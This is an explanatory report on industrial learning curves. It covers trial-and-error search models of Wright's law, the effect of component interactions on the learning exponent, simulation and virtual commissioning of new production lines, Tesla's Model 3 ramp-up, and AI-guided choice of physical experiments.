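Learning seems to depend on more than output, since similar plants can learn at very different rates. Dutton and Thomas found progress ratios from 55 percent to 108 percent, and at 108 percent, cost rises with every doubling of cumulative output. Rates can also vary widely within a company. *Accelerated Learning by Experimentation*, by Bohn and Lapré, describes a chipmaker where the cumulative production needed to raise yield by 10 percentage points varied by a factor of more than twenty. They attribute the difference partly to better systems for experiments and observation, and partly to the amount of resources the company gave to experiments.

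Deliberate learning seems to matter most at the start. Lapré cites work by N. W. Hatch and D. C. Mowery on chip factories, where yields in early manufacturing rose with the cumulative amount of engineering, not with the volume produced. In more mature processes, both contributed. Bekaert, a maker of steel wire, set up one production line as a place to experiment. Lapré and Van Wassenhove found in *Creating and Transferring Knowledge for Productivity Improvement in Factories* that this approach was very successful, and that the line's productivity tracked the number of improvement projects it had completed. Other lines at the company struggled to do the same, a problem of copying know-how between plants.

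Running more projects does not always speed up learning. In *Behind the Learning Curve*, Lapré, Mukherjee and Van Wassenhove examined a decade of quality projects in one factory and found that only a quarter of them sped up the reduction of waste. Those projects produced both an explanation of why something happened and a remedy tested in operation. Projects that produced an explanation without a tested remedy slowed the factory down. Many of those explanations came from the company's central research laboratory, where conditions were too different from full-scale production.

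An AI system used during a ramp-up can generate plausible explanations for a defect in minutes, but staff who act on them before checking them on the line may disrupt a process that was already improving. The system would help more if it also shortened the checks or reduced their number, since experiments take time away from making saleable output.

R. E. Bohn's "stages of knowledge", which Lapré describes, help identify what knowledge is missing in a given case. Bohn separates knowing how an input affects the product from knowing how to keep that input at the right level. In learning an input's effect, people start out not knowing that it matters, then learn the direction of the effect, then its size, and finally develop a scientific model of it. In learning to control the input, they start out unaware of it, then learn to measure it, then to control its average, and finally to control its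 variation.

The developers of the placing machine did not know that board colour mattered, so they were at the first stage. The engineer understood at once how the loose screws could cause drift, but had wrongly assumed that thread-locking glue would keep them tight. A statistical model of the line's data can estimate the size of an effect very well, but only for inputs that someone has thought to measure.

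### What people could know beforehand

These studies suggest a rough division of what the people running a new line have to learn. They could find out some of it before production starts, by asking the right people or by testing with real materials:

- how much the plant's parts and materials vary, as with the yellow boards
- how a machine behaves with the real material, such as solder paste, instead of a convenient substitute
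- which parts and steps are new in each version of the product, and therefore where defects are likely to return
- at least some of the mistakes in the placing of tools and the order of operations, which the car plant's teams corrected only after production had begun

Other things become clear only on the running line:

- which stations cause most of the defects in practice
- how machines drift, loosen and wear in daily use
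- what operators want from a machine once they use it every day
- how a change to one step affects the machines at another, as with the thinner film on the circuit boards
- whether a remedy from the laboratory still works at full scale

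## Why trial and error produces a power law

A plant gets better by trying changes and keeping the ones that work. In a small family of mathematical models, this process can produce Wright's law even when the plant picks its changes at random. Cost in these models depends on the number of attempts, not on the number of units made. If AI lets a plant try more changes per unit, the models imply a lower cost at any given output but the same learning exponent. A larger exponent requires either a design in which changing one part affects fewer of the others, or a search method that keeps its advantage over random trials as improvements get harder to find.

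### Searching for a cheaper method

The basic model comes from J. F. Muth's *Search Theory and the Manufacturing Progress Function* (1986). A manufacturer has one operation to carry out and a fixed population of possible methods, each with its own cost. The manufacturer tries a method at random and adopts it only if it costs less than the current one. Each attempt is one learning cycle.

Suppose each attempt picks a method at random, and the costs of the possible methods are spread evenly between 0 and 1. If the current method costs c, the chance that an attempt finds a cheaper one is c, and the cheaper method costs c/2 on average. At a cost of 0.5, one attempt in two succeeds, compared with one in four at 0.25 and one in eight at 0.125. Each success roughly halves the cost, which doubles the expected wait for the next success. Cost therefore halves each time the number of attempts doubles,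 which is a power law with b = 1. The exact average cost after t attempts is 1/(1 + t), or 0.1 after 9 attempts and 0.01 after 99.

Cheap methods are usually rarer than this. Let the chance of drawing a method that costs less than c be proportional to c^γ, where γ measures how hard it is to find an improvement. With γ = 1 the costs are spread evenly, as above. With γ = 3, halving the cost that a new method has to beat makes success eight times rarer. After t attempts, the best method found so far should be roughly a one-in-t find, so

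c^γ ≈ 1/t, which gives c ≈ t^(−1/γ)

The learning exponent is therefore 1/γ, and a γ of 3 gives almost exactly the classic 80 percent curve. After many attempts, only the cheap end of the distribution can still produce an improvement, so the rest hardly matters. *Quantifying dynamics of failure across science, startups, and security* (Yin, Wang and colleagues, 2019) gives the precise condition: near the lowest possible cost, the share of methods cheaper than a given cost must shrink as a power of the difference between that cost and the lowest one. If the lowest possible cost is above zero, for example because the plant has to buy materials, the power law applies only to the cost above that floor, and the curve for total cost eventually flattens.

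Muth noted that the theory also fits some of the ways real learning curves depart from a smooth power law. Improvement is slower at first than the later power law would suggest. In the even-spread example, going from one attempt to two lowers the average cost by a third, whereas the power law would halve it. Gains also arrive irregularly and eventually stop.

### When changing one part disturbs others

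The many operations on a production line affect one another. *The Production Recipes Approach to Modeling Technological Innovation* (Auerswald et al., 2000) represents a line as a recipe, a complete description of the engineering process, in which replacing one element changes the cost of the elements it interacts with. With the right parameter values, the model's simulated experience curves matched real ones, but this is fairly weak support because the model had six parameters to adjust.

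McNerney and colleagues simplified the recipe model until they could solve it mathematically. Their design consists of n components, which can be parts of a product or steps in a process. One component might be the step of moving a box across a room, which a forklift does now and a conveyor belt could do later. A change to any component alters the costs of d components, counting itself. Each attempt then goes as follows:

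1. Pick a component at random.
2. Look up which components depend on it, using a table called a design structure matrix.
3. Draw a new random cost for each of those components.
4. Keep all the new costs if their sum is lower than before, and otherwise reject all of them.

Because the plant has to accept or reject the whole group, linked components are much harder to improve. With evenly spread costs, a single component that costs 0.1 has a one-in-ten chance of improving at each attempt. If three linked components cost 0.1 each, the three new draws must add up to less than 0.3, and the chance of that is 0.3³/6, or about 1 in 220. Once the costs have halved, the single component's chance is half what it was, while the linked group's chance is an eighth. McNerney and colleagues show that in the long run cost falls as a power of the number of attempts, with

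b = 1/(γ × d\*)

Here γ is the difficulty of improving an individual component, as in Muth's model, and d\* is the design complexity. If changing any component affects the same number of components, d\* is that number. The total number of components does not affect the exponent. A battery cell with 140 production steps would take longer to reach its power law than a product with 14, but its final slope would be the same if d\* were the same for both.

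In most real designs, some components disturb many others and some disturb few. A component can get cheaper when the plant works on it directly, or when the plant works on another component that affects it. Over time, the route that disturbs the fewest components produces most of the gains. Suppose that three steps in making a battery electrode are linked like this:

| Step that engineers change | Steps whose costs change | Number disturbed |
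|---|---|---|
| Coating | Coating, drying, pressing | 3 |
| Drying | Drying | 1 |
| Pressing | Drying, pressing | 2 |

Engineers can improve drying without disturbing any other step. Improving pressing disturbs two steps, counting pressing itself. The cost of coating changes only when they work on coating, which disturbs all three. Coating is therefore the bottleneck. It sets d\* at 3, even though the average number of steps disturbed is 2, and in the long run it accounts for nearly all the remaining cost. Simplifying the dryer would not change the long-run slope. But if engineers could change coating without disturbing drying, d\* would fall to 2, and with γ = 1 the exponent would rise from 1/3 to 1/2.

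Bottlenecks also make progress uneven. McNerney and colleagues ran 50,000 simulations for each of three designs with seven components. Cost fell fairly steadily when four components tied as the slowest to improve. With a single slowest component, cost stayed flat for long periods, then dropped sharply when an attempt to improve that component succeeded. A manager could easily mistake one of these flat periods for the end of improvement.

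### Attempts and units

These models do not include production volume. To compare them with data, researchers need a measurable substitute for attempts, and they usually use cumulative output. McNerney and colleagues list cumulative investment, research spending and time as alternatives, and say the best choice is seriously disputed.

If a plant always makes one attempt per hundred units, cost has the same exponent against attempts as against output. If that ratio changes over time, the exponents differ. For example, suppose a line with γd\* = 3 keeps a small engineering team while production grows quickly, so that attempts grow only as the square root of cumulative output. Its exponent against output would be 1/6 instead of 1/3, and its progress ratio 89 percent instead of 79. Two plants with identical machines could therefore have quite different learning curves because one tested more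 changes per unit.

Several studies that Lapré reviews suggest output is an imperfect measure of attempts. Ittner and colleagues found that cumulative quality engineering and design engineering both reduced defect rates. Arthur and Huntley found that costs at a car-parts plant fell with the number of employee suggestions it had put into practice. Li and Rajagopalan found that the cumulative number of defective units explained learning better than the number of good ones, perhaps because defects give people a reason to try something.

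People do not always make an attempt when they see a problem. Tucker and colleagues observed 120 problems that hospital nurses ran into. In 92 percent of cases, the nurses dealt with the immediate difficulty and ignored its possible causes. They were busy, and patching the problem made them feel competent. A factory whose staff behave the same way could produce thousands of units while making very few attempts in the models' sense.

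### More attempts or simpler interactions

Suppose a line has γd\* = 3 and a first-unit cost of $100,000. Its exponent is 1/3 and its progress ratio about 79 percent. The table compares this line with one that makes ten times as many attempts per unit, and with one whose d\* is half as large:

| Unit | Original line | Ten times the attempts per unit | Half the d\* |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $100,000 | $46,400 | $100,000 |
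| 10 | $46,400 | $21,500 | $21,500 |
| 100 | $21,500 | $10,000 | $4,600 |
| 1,000 | $10,000 | $4,600 | $1,000 |

Making ten times as many attempts per unit multiplies cost at any given output by 10^(−1/3), or about 46 percent. The progress ratio remains 79 percent, so the learning curve looks as if the first unit had cost less, and the line reaches $10,000 at unit 100 instead of unit 1,000. Halving d\* doubles the exponent to 2/3 and lowers the progress ratio to about 63 percent. At unit 10 this reduces unit cost as much as the extra attempts do, and after that it reduces it more. The dollar amounts are only illustrative, since the power law appears only after many attempts and a real product has some costs that searching cannot remove.

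Extra attempts have steeply diminishing returns, especially on more entangled lines. At γd\* = 3, halving the cost at a given output takes eight times as many attempts. On a more entangled line with γd\* = 6, it takes 64 times as many, and a tenfold increase in attempts would cut the cost by only 32 percent.

A tenfold increase is also hard to achieve if every attempt needs time on the machines. Simulated attempts could help, but only to the extent that changes that work in the simulation also work on the real line. The models also assume that a failed attempt does no harm, because the plant goes back to its old method. But according to Lapré, Adler and Clark studied two departments and found that engineering activity raised productivity in one and disrupted production in the other. A plant that tests ten times as many changes therefore needs a way to test them without spoiling saleable output.

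Reducing d\* has limits of its own. In *Artifact interactions retard technological improvement* (2017), Basnet and Magee describe the engineer Daniel Whitney's argument about why parts interact more in some products than in others. The circuits on a chip process information at very low power, so designers can isolate them from one another. Machines that combine mechanical, electrical and optical parts handle much more power. Their parts must be matched to transfer that power efficiently, and they produce heat and other side effects in proportion to it. Limits on weight and space also push designers to give one part several jobs. If Whitney is right, the physics of a robot will keep its d\* higher than a chip designer would accept, whatever tools its designers use. But his argument is about products, and even a chip with well-separated circuits can require a production process whose steps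 strongly affect each other.

### What a reasoning search would change

Engineers do not choose changes at random. McNerney and colleagues acknowledge that an intelligent designer should do better by drawing on science and past designs. Stuart Kauffman and José Lobo, two of the economist Philip Auerswald's co-authors on the recipe model, later made a similar criticism in a patent application with William Macready. *Method for optimal search on a technology landscape* (2004) states that models that sample at random from a fixed distribution typically ignore important aspects of how firms search.

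Better judgment about which changes to try can lower cost without making the learning curve steeper. Suppose an AI system could reject nine out of ten proposed changes on paper without ever rejecting a good one. Each physical trial would then be worth ten random ones, and cost would fall to the same 46 percent. The exponent would not change, because the system's advantage over random search would remain tenfold even after most of the easy improvements were gone.

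For the learning exponent to rise, the advantage has to grow as the line improves. If better proposals changed the chance of beating a cost c from c³ to c², they would double the chance of success at c = 0.5, multiply it by 10 at c = 0.1 and by 100 at c = 0.01. γ would fall from 3 to 2, and the progress ratio for independent components from 79 to 71 percent. McNerney and colleagues allow for this, because they treat γ as partly a measure of how effective inventors are. In the extreme case, a search that always had the same chance of cutting cost by the same percentage would make cost fall exponentially with the number of attempts. Whether AI could achieve any of this is in dispute. Engineers in wartime factories also reasoned about what to try, and their costs still roughly followed a power law, so the exponents in the historical data already include the benefit of ordinary human judgment.

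Theory could help most with linked components. In the model, a change to the coating step gives the drying and pressing steps new random costs, so an improvement depends on luck with all three. An engineer who understands how the coating affects drying can adjust the dryer at the same time. This lowers the effective d\* without changing the equipment, and an AI system with a good model of the process might coordinate adjustments to more steps at once than a person could.

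Understanding can also change which methods are available to try. Evenson and Kislev (1976), in *A Stochastic Model of Applied Research*, treat applied research as a search through a given distribution of possibilities and basic research as shifting that distribution. How much applied research achieves depends on the gap between basic knowledge and the technology in use. If both kinds of research continue at a constant level, technology eventually advances only as fast as basic knowledge. For a factory, this suggests that faster searching would give a large gain while it closed the gap, and that later gains would depend on new knowledge about the process.

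The models also involve very little memory. The plant keeps its best method but has no record of its failures, so it can draw the same bad idea again. When there are many possible methods, repeats are rare, and a list of failures would prevent few wasted trials. A model by Yin and colleagues shows that forgetting successes does much more damage. For each component of a new attempt, a person either reuses the best version from the last k attempts or creates a new version at random, and is more likely to create one when the old version is poor. If k is below a threshold, quality soon stops improving because the person forgets good versions before building on them. Just above the threshold, improvement follows a power law, and remembering about one more attempt makes it as fast as it would be with a perfect memory.

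Yin and colleagues tested the model on start-up companies, terrorist attacks and applications for medical research grants. In all three, the intervals between attempts shrank roughly as a power law for those who eventually succeeded, but did not shrink for those who never did. These data don't come from factories, but they suggest that a plant could get most of the benefit of memory from a reliable record of its recent best settings. Such a record may be worth having, because the car plant that Levitt and colleagues studied seemed to keep losing some of what it had learned.

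### How well the evidence supports the models

A learning curve that follows a power law is weak evidence for random search, because other processes produce the same shape. *Learning curves in natural and artificial systems* (Novikov, 2026) identifies three mechanisms whose curves are indistinguishable. In one, a learner meets situations at random and, in the simplest version, can handle each one after meeting it once. Errors then fall exponentially if all situations are equally common, but as a power law if a few are common and very many are rare. For example, if the k-th most common problem occurs with frequency proportional to k^(−1.5), the share of units that run into an unsolved problem eventually falls with an exponent of 1/3, which is the same 79 percent curve as before.

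The two explanations have different implications for AI. Testing more changes speeds up learning in Muth's model, but in Novikov's a plant has to encounter the rare problems first. Testing more coating recipes will not reveal that one supplier in fifty sends boards of the wrong colour. Most of the faults that von Hippel and Tyre studied came to light because someone ran the machine in the factory, which fits Novikov's mechanism better than Muth's. Both processes probably operate in a real ramp-up, so the 46 percent figure applies at most to the part of the cost that a plant can lower by testing ideas it could already think of, not to the part caused by faults it has yet to encounter.

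Variation between plants could be a better test than the average curve. Jovanovic (1995) argues that a theory of learning should explain why equally experienced producers differ in productivity, which a formula for the average does not explain. In the model by McNerney and colleagues, plants that build the same product should differ most when a single component is the bottleneck, because each plant's cost then depends on when it happens to find the few big improvements.

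The most direct evidence on interactions comes from Basnet and Magee, who compared 27 technologies whose performance improved by 3 to 65 percent a year. To estimate how much the parts of each technology interact, they took about 100 of its most-cited patents and counted six word roots that inventors tend to use when describing conflicts or side effects, such as "prevent", "undesirable" and "overcome". Aircraft patents used these words most and CT scanner patents least. Technologies whose patents used them less tended to improve faster, as the theory predicts. The correlation between the improvement rate and the inverse of the word count was 0.56, and it stayed between 0.41 and 0.81 in 20 random subsets of 14 technologies.

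This supports the claim that interactions slow improvement, but it is little evidence for the exact formula. A correlation of 0.56 accounts for just under a third of the variation in improvement rates. Word counts are a crude measure of d\*, since inventors may write "prevent" for many reasons. The study also measured improvement per year, and some technologies may have improved faster because more people were working on them. It covered whole technologies over decades, whereas a ramp-up involves one production line over months.

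Basnet and Magee would have preferred to use design structure matrices, but they could find only one for a technology with a known improvement rate. γ is even harder to measure separately from the learning curve it is supposed to explain. Until someone does so, γd\* = 3 is chosen to match the usual 80 percent curve and does not independently predict it. A manufacturer with several lines could run a better test than the patent study. It could map which steps disturb which before each line opens, log every change its engineers try, and check whether the lines with fewer interactions improve more per attempt.

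## Finding problems in simulation before the line is built

Engineers can use simulation to find many of a new line's faults before the machines arrive, especially in the layout, the robots' movements and the control software. Simulation is much less reliable for steps that depend on chemistry, friction or wear. It also misses any factory condition that nobody thought to put into the model.

Rosenthal and Zuckerman (2025) made a much stronger claim in *AI Destroys the Old Learning Curve*, an opinion article published in the Wall Street Journal in October 2025. They argued that Wright's law assumes experience follows production, and that AI now lets experience come first because a company can run a simulation millions of times before it ships a single box. They wrote that the learning curve "collapses". If they are right, a new line could start near the bottom of its cost curve.

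### What engineers simulate

A material-flow model simulates how parts move through the plant. Engineers enter how long each machine takes per part, how often it breaks down, how long repairs last, how many parts fit between machines and which routes the forklifts take. The software then jumps from one event to the next, such as a machine finishing a part or a queue filling up, and reports the line's output and where parts pile up.

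Suppose two machines in a row each take one minute per part and each run 90 percent of the time, breaking down independently. With no storage space, or buffer, between them, the pair works only when both machines do. That is 81 percent of the time, or about 49 parts an hour. A very large buffer would raise output to close to 54. A simulation can estimate how much of that gain a buffer of ten parts would deliver.

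In an existing plant, engineers calibrate such a model by adjusting it until it reproduces the logged output. A new line has no logs, so they take breakdown rates from suppliers or from similar machines, and small errors in those rates compound across the line. If 20 machines stand in a row with no buffers and each is available 99 percent of the time, the line runs 82 percent of the time. At 97 percent each, it runs 54 percent of the time.

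To simulate a robot, engineers load the shapes of the arm, the parts and the surrounding equipment into software, along with the arm's speeds, joint limits and program. The software moves a virtual arm along its path and reports collisions and the time each unit takes. *Embodied intelligent industrial robotics* (2025) describes commercial packages that also check the line for obstructions and plan work shared by several welding robots. To calibrate the model, engineers measure where the real robot and its fixtures stand, because a fixture a few millimetres from its drawn position can make a path that worked in simulation fail. Parts that bend, stick or slip are harder to model than rigid ones. Some packages can handle flexible parts, but only after someone measures how they bend.

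Engineers can also test the control software on a virtual line, a practice called virtual commissioning. The software runs on programmable logic controllers, industrial computers that read a line's sensors and switch its motors and valves. A model of the machines sends simulated sensor readings to the controller, which runs its real program and returns commands that move the simulated machines. *CoFacS* (2025), a simulated factory for security research, runs five controllers this way, with the same 20-millisecond cycle as the physical equipment it copies.

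*Multi-Agent Framework Leveraging Knowledge Graphs for Virtual Commissioning Models* (Diekmann, Nitzler and colleagues, 2026) uses a laboratory line. At one station, a cylinder stops a carrier on the conveyor, another releases one shell from a stack, and a third lowers the shell onto the carrier. If the program lowers the shell before the carrier arrives, the mistake is obvious on the virtual line and takes minutes to correct. But a real sensor may miss a carrier because it is dirty or out of position, while a virtual one normally detects every carrier. Engineers can check the model's timing and signals against the real station only once the station is built.

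Diekmann and colleagues reserve the term "digital twin" for a model that stays synchronised with a physical machine, so a model built before the line exists does not yet qualify. Companies often use the term for both. A synchronised twin can also help after start-up. In von Hippel and Tyre's study, a thinner plastic film disrupted a laser inspection machine. The engineers could have tried the film on a twin first, provided that the twin included the laser's optics.

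The fourth kind of model predicts what a process does to the material. Semiconductor Engineering's *Powering Efficiency* reports on a talk by Joseph Ervin of Lam Research, a chip equipment maker, about a virtual wafer. The software takes the mask design and the sequence of process steps, simulates each deposition, etch and clean, and predicts the resulting structure. Engineers can then look for the causes of several defects at once instead of one by one.

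Calibrating such a model takes measurements from real wafers, so some physical runs have to come first. The model is also likely to fail when it leaves out the real cause of a defect, such as a contaminated chamber or an unusual batch of chemicals.

### What AI adds

A detailed physical simulation can take hours, which limits how many settings engineers can compare. To compare more, they can run the simulation a few hundred times, train a neural network on the results and use the network as a fast approximation, called a surrogate model. *Virtualization as a New Scaling Law for Semiconductor Devices Beyond Geometric Scaling* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes surrogates that imitate detailed chip simulations in real time. It also describes networks whose training incorporates the governing physical equations, so they rely less on data.

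A surrogate is most reliable near the settings in its training data. When engineers search a million settings for the best one, they also tend to pick settings whose performance the surrogate overestimates. They therefore have to check the best candidates in the full simulation and then on real material.

Faster calculation does not help a company that has no model of its line, and many companies have none. The industry association Silicon Saxony reports that, according to the research institute Fraunhofer IWU, machine makers in Saxony often do not use virtual commissioning yet. One obstacle is the work of connecting the control program to the mechanical model. The two are usually in separate software tools, and an engineer who understands both has to work out which variable in the program drives which moving part.

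Diekmann and colleagues, most of whom work at Siemens, tried to automate part of this. They extracted about 52,000 elements of the control program and 3,400 elements of the mechanical model from their small laboratory line and stored them in a database along with their connections. AI agents then used the database to answer questions about the line, write scripts to create virtual sensors and actuators, and match control variables to simulated parts. On 16 test queries, each run ten times, the system scored 94.8 percent, compared with 49 percent for a single agent with the same data.

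A language model without the plant data scored zero, but that is a weak comparison because it had no information about how the line was wired. The system used GPT-4o, a model from 2024, so current models could probably do more. Even a much better model would need complete plant data, and Diekmann and colleagues still require an expert to check the result. They covered only early steps in building a simulation model and did not measure how many engineering hours the system saved.

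AI can also search for better layouts by moving machines, changing buffers and rerouting forklifts in a flow model. Each attempt takes seconds of computing instead of days of rebuilding. In the trial-and-error models, a line with γd\* = 3 needs a thousand times as many attempts to cut its costs to a tenth, which is impractical on real machines but easy in software. The reduction would apply only to costs that the simulator reproduces correctly, so costs from problems it misses, such as a sticky gripper, would not fall.

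Developers can also train robot skills in simulation. They let a control program practise a task, such as inserting a plug, in thousands of virtual copies of a workstation, and reward it when it succeeds. They vary the friction, lighting and position of the parts between copies so that the program does not depend on one exact setting.

This kind of variation can reveal some problems caused by conditions that nobody has told the developers about. The developers of the placing machine that von Hippel and Tyre studied didn't know that the factory used yellow boards, on which the machine's camera failed. Testing the camera on boards of random colours would have revealed the failure, but the developers would still have had to think of varying the colour. Although today's production-line simulators are mature for conventional equipment, *Embodied intelligent industrial robotics* also finds a significant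 gap between them and what AI-controlled robots need.

### Results in working plants

In January, Siemens (2026) announced that PepsiCo had raised throughput by 20 percent on the first deployment of Siemens's new digital-twin software, which uses Nvidia's graphics libraries. Siemens says elsewhere that the gain came within three months at one American Gatorade plant. The 20 percent is a company figure, and Blake (2026) noted in September, in *Manufacturing AI Boosts PepsiCo Output 20%*, that nobody had published an independent validation.

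The PepsiCo plant was already running, so the engineers could calibrate the model against real machines, conveyors and pallet routes. Their result gives little reason to expect a new line to run 20 percent faster from its first day, which would let it make its thousandth unit after 8.3 months instead of 10. A new line loses much of its early output to defects and stoppages, which a flow model takes as inputs and does not reduce.

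Siemens also reports that the software identifies up to 90 percent of potential issues before any physical change, and that PepsiCo's capital spending fell by 10 to 15 percent. The 90 percent figure is hard to interpret because Siemens does not explain how it counted potential issues. A company can calculate the share of a line's faults found in simulation only after the line has run long enough for the remaining faults to appear.

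Some companies report time savings. Siemens' *Virtual commissioning*, an undated product page, reports that PIA Automation Austria cut the downtime for optimising a customer's system from nine weeks to three. *Tesla's Big Model 3 Bet Is Riding on This Risky Strategy* (Toh, 2017) reported that Audi had simulated the tools, the assembly line and the whole factory for its new plant in Mexico. Audi put the saving at 30 percent of the usual time to launch production. Launch time is closer to the question of ramp-up than PepsiCo's throughput is, but the climb to full output comes after launch.

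The recent chip figures concern development work, and they too come from companies. At the conference that Semiconductor Engineering covered, Timothy Costa of Nvidia said the company's software libraries made simulations of chip devices 20 to 100 times faster. Laura Matz of the German chemicals company Merck KGaA initially estimated that algorithms could halve the number of wafers needed to optimise a new material. That would save time only if engineers would otherwise have run the wafers one after another; if they run them side by side, it would mostly save money. Matz also warned that speeding up one step of development saves little time if the next step stays slow, and that nobody knows whether a material works until a factory has fully processed it.

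The time saved is hard to measure independently because no two start-ups go the same way. *Nutzen der virtuellen Inbetriebnahme* (2006), an early German experiment, dealt with this by having two groups of programmers write control software for the same plant, one with virtual commissioning and one without. A manufacturer that opens several similar lines could run the same kind of comparison today and follow each line until it reaches full output.

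### Tesla's Model 3

In spring 2017 Tesla was about to build its Model 3 in far larger numbers than any of its earlier cars. Most carmakers first do trial runs with cheap prototype tools, known as soft tooling, and order the permanent ones once the parts fit. According to Toh, Tesla ordered permanent equipment without this step. Musk told investors that "advanced analytical techniques" would help, which Toh took to mean computer simulation.

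Tesla used soft tooling to rehearse production of the Model X, but the schedule was so tight that it had to order the final tools before it could apply what it had learned. A simulation has the same problem if its results arrive after the company has ordered the machines.

Fortune (2017) reported that Tesla made only 260 Model 3s in the third quarter of 2017, far below its forecast. Much of the factory could already run faster in short bursts. Tesla's *TSLA Update Letter 2017 3Q* (2017) lists rates of more than 1,000 units a week in stamping, painting and drive units, and about 500 in body welding and final assembly. The main constraint was the line that packed battery cells into modules, four of which go into each car. DW reported that Tesla had to redesign part of that process and moved its target of 5,000 cars a week from December 2017 to late in the first quarter of 2018.

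Tesla missed the new date as well, and built 2,270 cars in its best week in April. In a letter to shareholders, Tesla (2018) admitted to adding "too much automation too quickly". The company replaced full automation with manual or semi-automatic work on parts of the battery module line, in part of the material-handling system and at two steps of final assembly. Jalopnik's *Tesla Q1 2018 Report* (2018) describes one of the failures, a robot that placed fibreglass mats on top of battery packs. According to Fortune (2018), Musk told shareholders that automating tasks that are very easy for a person but hard for a robot had been a major mistake.

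In the last week of June, Tesla built roughly 7,000 cars. Its older models had been running at about 2,000 a week, so about 5,000 of the cars were Model 3s. Tesla reached that number six months later than originally planned.

Tesla did not publish what it had modelled, so this is not a clean test of simulation. Soft tooling might not have prevented the delay either, since it mainly checks whether doors, panels and dashboards fit, and the worst trouble was in the battery modules. Most of the automation worked, including body welding and drive units. A soft mat is much harder for a robot to handle than a steel panel. A motion model can show that the arm reaches the battery pack in time without hitting anything, but still leave out how the mat folds or slides. The trouble with material flow is harder for advocates of simulation to explain, because simulators should handle flow well.

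### When experience can come before production

Long before AI made simulation cheap, economists and management researchers were asking whether firms could learn before production began. In *Knowledge, Integration, and the Locus of Learning*, Pisano (1994) studied 23 projects to develop manufacturing processes for new drugs, some of them traditional chemicals and others from biotechnology. He compared how much each project emphasised laboratory experiments, which he called "learning-before-doing", with how long development took.

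More emphasis on laboratory work went with faster development in the chemical projects but did not seem to shorten development in the biotechnology projects. Pisano attributes the difference to chemists' deep theoretical and practical knowledge of their processes, which let them learn in a laboratory what would matter in a plant. Biotechnology production was still closer to an art. Developers who do not know which differences between the laboratory and the plant matter cannot reproduce those differences in advance.

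The same reasoning applies to simulation, perhaps even more strongly, because a simulation contains only the theory and data its makers gave it, while a laboratory experiment uses real material and can produce results nobody expected. Control logic and the movement of rigid parts resemble Pisano's chemical processes, because engineers know the rules well. Laying a limp mat on a battery pack or coating an electrode with a new slurry is closer to biotechnology, because the rules are less well known.

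Pisano's evidence covers only 23 projects in one industry, and the projects for which managers chose more laboratory work may have differed in other ways. It also measures development time, not ramp-up time. Biotechnologists have learned a great deal since 1994, so a process that was an art then may be predictable now. AI could speed up that change by fitting better models to data from early runs. Wang and colleagues expect chipmakers to increasingly reserve physical runs for calibrating and validating such models, but they do not measure how far the industry has moved in that direction.

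In chipmaking, even knowledge gained on real equipment doesn't always transfer to a new line. In *Process Innovation and Learning by Doing in Semiconductor Manufacturing*, Hatch and Mowery found that some of what engineers learn while developing a process is specific to the place where they develop it, and is effectively lost when the process moves to the factory. A simulation calibrated on a development line would probably have the same problem until engineers recalibrated it on the factory line.

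Rosenthal and Zuckerman's claim therefore holds best for the decisions they discuss, such as warehouse space, capacity and routing. For a new production process, the number of simulated runs is a poor measure of experience. If every board in the model is green, a million runs will produce no failures on yellow boards. The placing machine in von Hippel and Tyre's study also failed to pick up components with tilted heat sinks. Its developers did not know that such components existed, so more simulated runs would not have revealed the problem.

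Von Hippel and Tyre accept that a complete and accurate simulation could expose every such failure earlier, in the laboratory. They cite flight simulators, which are so accurate that airlines count time in them as equivalent to flying. Factories could try to approach that accuracy by using real samples, maintenance records and measurements from older lines in their models. Building such a model takes effort, so Rosenthal and Zuckerman's suggestion that experience scales "at no real cost" applies only to extra runs once the model exists.

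### How much time simulation would save

Suppose a new line has 100 start-up faults and simulation finds 80 of them before the machines arrive. If every fault takes one day to diagnose and fix on the real line, and the staff deal with them one at a time, the work shrinks from 100 days to 20. But the faults that simulation misses are likely to be the slow ones, because a cause that engineers failed to put into a model is also a cause they will not suspect at first. The saving then depends on how much longer those 20 faults take:

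| Days for each missed fault | Total without simulation | Total with simulation | Time saved |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 days | 20 days | 80% |
| 4 | 160 days | 80 days | 50% |
| 8 | 240 days | 160 days | 33% |
| 16 | 400 days | 320 days | 20% |

In general, if simulation finds a share s of the faults and a missed fault takes r times as long as one it finds, the share of time saved is

s / (s + (1 − s) × r)

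Nobody has measured r for a modern line, but the cases Tyre and von Hippel followed suggest it could be large. One engineer recognised two loose screws as soon as he saw the machine, while another had to move between the plant and the laboratory seven times to trace a similar fault to a worn coupling. A model built before start-up would tend to leave out causes such as wear.

Fixing faults in simulation would improve the line's output more than its schedule. If each unsolved fault independently spoils 1 percent of units, the yield is 37 percent with 100 faults and 82 percent with 20. A company could sell far more units from the first weeks, even if it reached full production only a third sooner.

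Real plants have several engineers working in parallel, so one fault that takes long to fix can determine when the ramp-up ends. If five engineers divide the work in the 240-day case, it takes 48 days. With simulation, 160 days of work remain, which would take them 32. But if one of the faults missed in simulation needs 40 days by itself, for instance because each test of a remedy takes a week, the ramp-up cannot end before day 40, and simulation saves only 8 days.

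Simulation would save more time if the easy faults had been delaying the discovery of the hard one. A line that keeps stopping because of bad control code may not run long enough to wear out a coupling or overheat a motor. If the hard fault takes 40 days to fix and would otherwise have appeared only on day 20, the ramp-up would have lasted 60 days, and clearing the easy faults in advance would save 20 days.

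A manufacturer deciding where to use AI should therefore compare better simulation with faster diagnosis on the running line. In the 240-day case, halving the time it takes to diagnose and fix the 20 hard faults would save 80 days of work, the same as finding all 80 easy faults in advance.

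## Using AI to choose fewer and better experiments

Engineers have to settle some questions by running the line, however good the simulation is. AI can reduce the number of these physical trials by using all the earlier results to choose each new trial. In tests on single process steps and similar small tasks, the better methods have cut the number or cost of trials by roughly a third to a half. A whole line is harder to improve this way, because random variation hides small improvements and hundreds of steps affect the final yield.

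### How software chooses the next trial

Suppose a coating line has two settings, oven temperature and belt speed. Engineers who tried ten values of each in every combination would need 100 trials. Bayesian optimization usually needs far fewer, because it fits a statistical model to past trials and uses the model to pick the most informative next one. It works as a loop:

1. Run a few first trials, perhaps eight, spread across the allowed range.
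2. Fit a model that gives a predicted yield and a margin of uncertainty for every combination of temperature and speed. The usual choice, a Gaussian process, assumes that similar settings give similar yields, so the uncertainty is small near past trials and large far from them.
3. Score the untested combinations and run the one with the highest score.
4. Add the result, refit the model and repeat. Stop when the yield meets the target, when the best remaining score is not worth the cost of a trial, or when the budget runs out.

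A common score is the expected improvement. This is the average amount by which a trial would beat the best result so far, counting a worse result as zero:

expected improvement = (m − best) × Φ(z) + s × φ(z), with z = (m − best)/s

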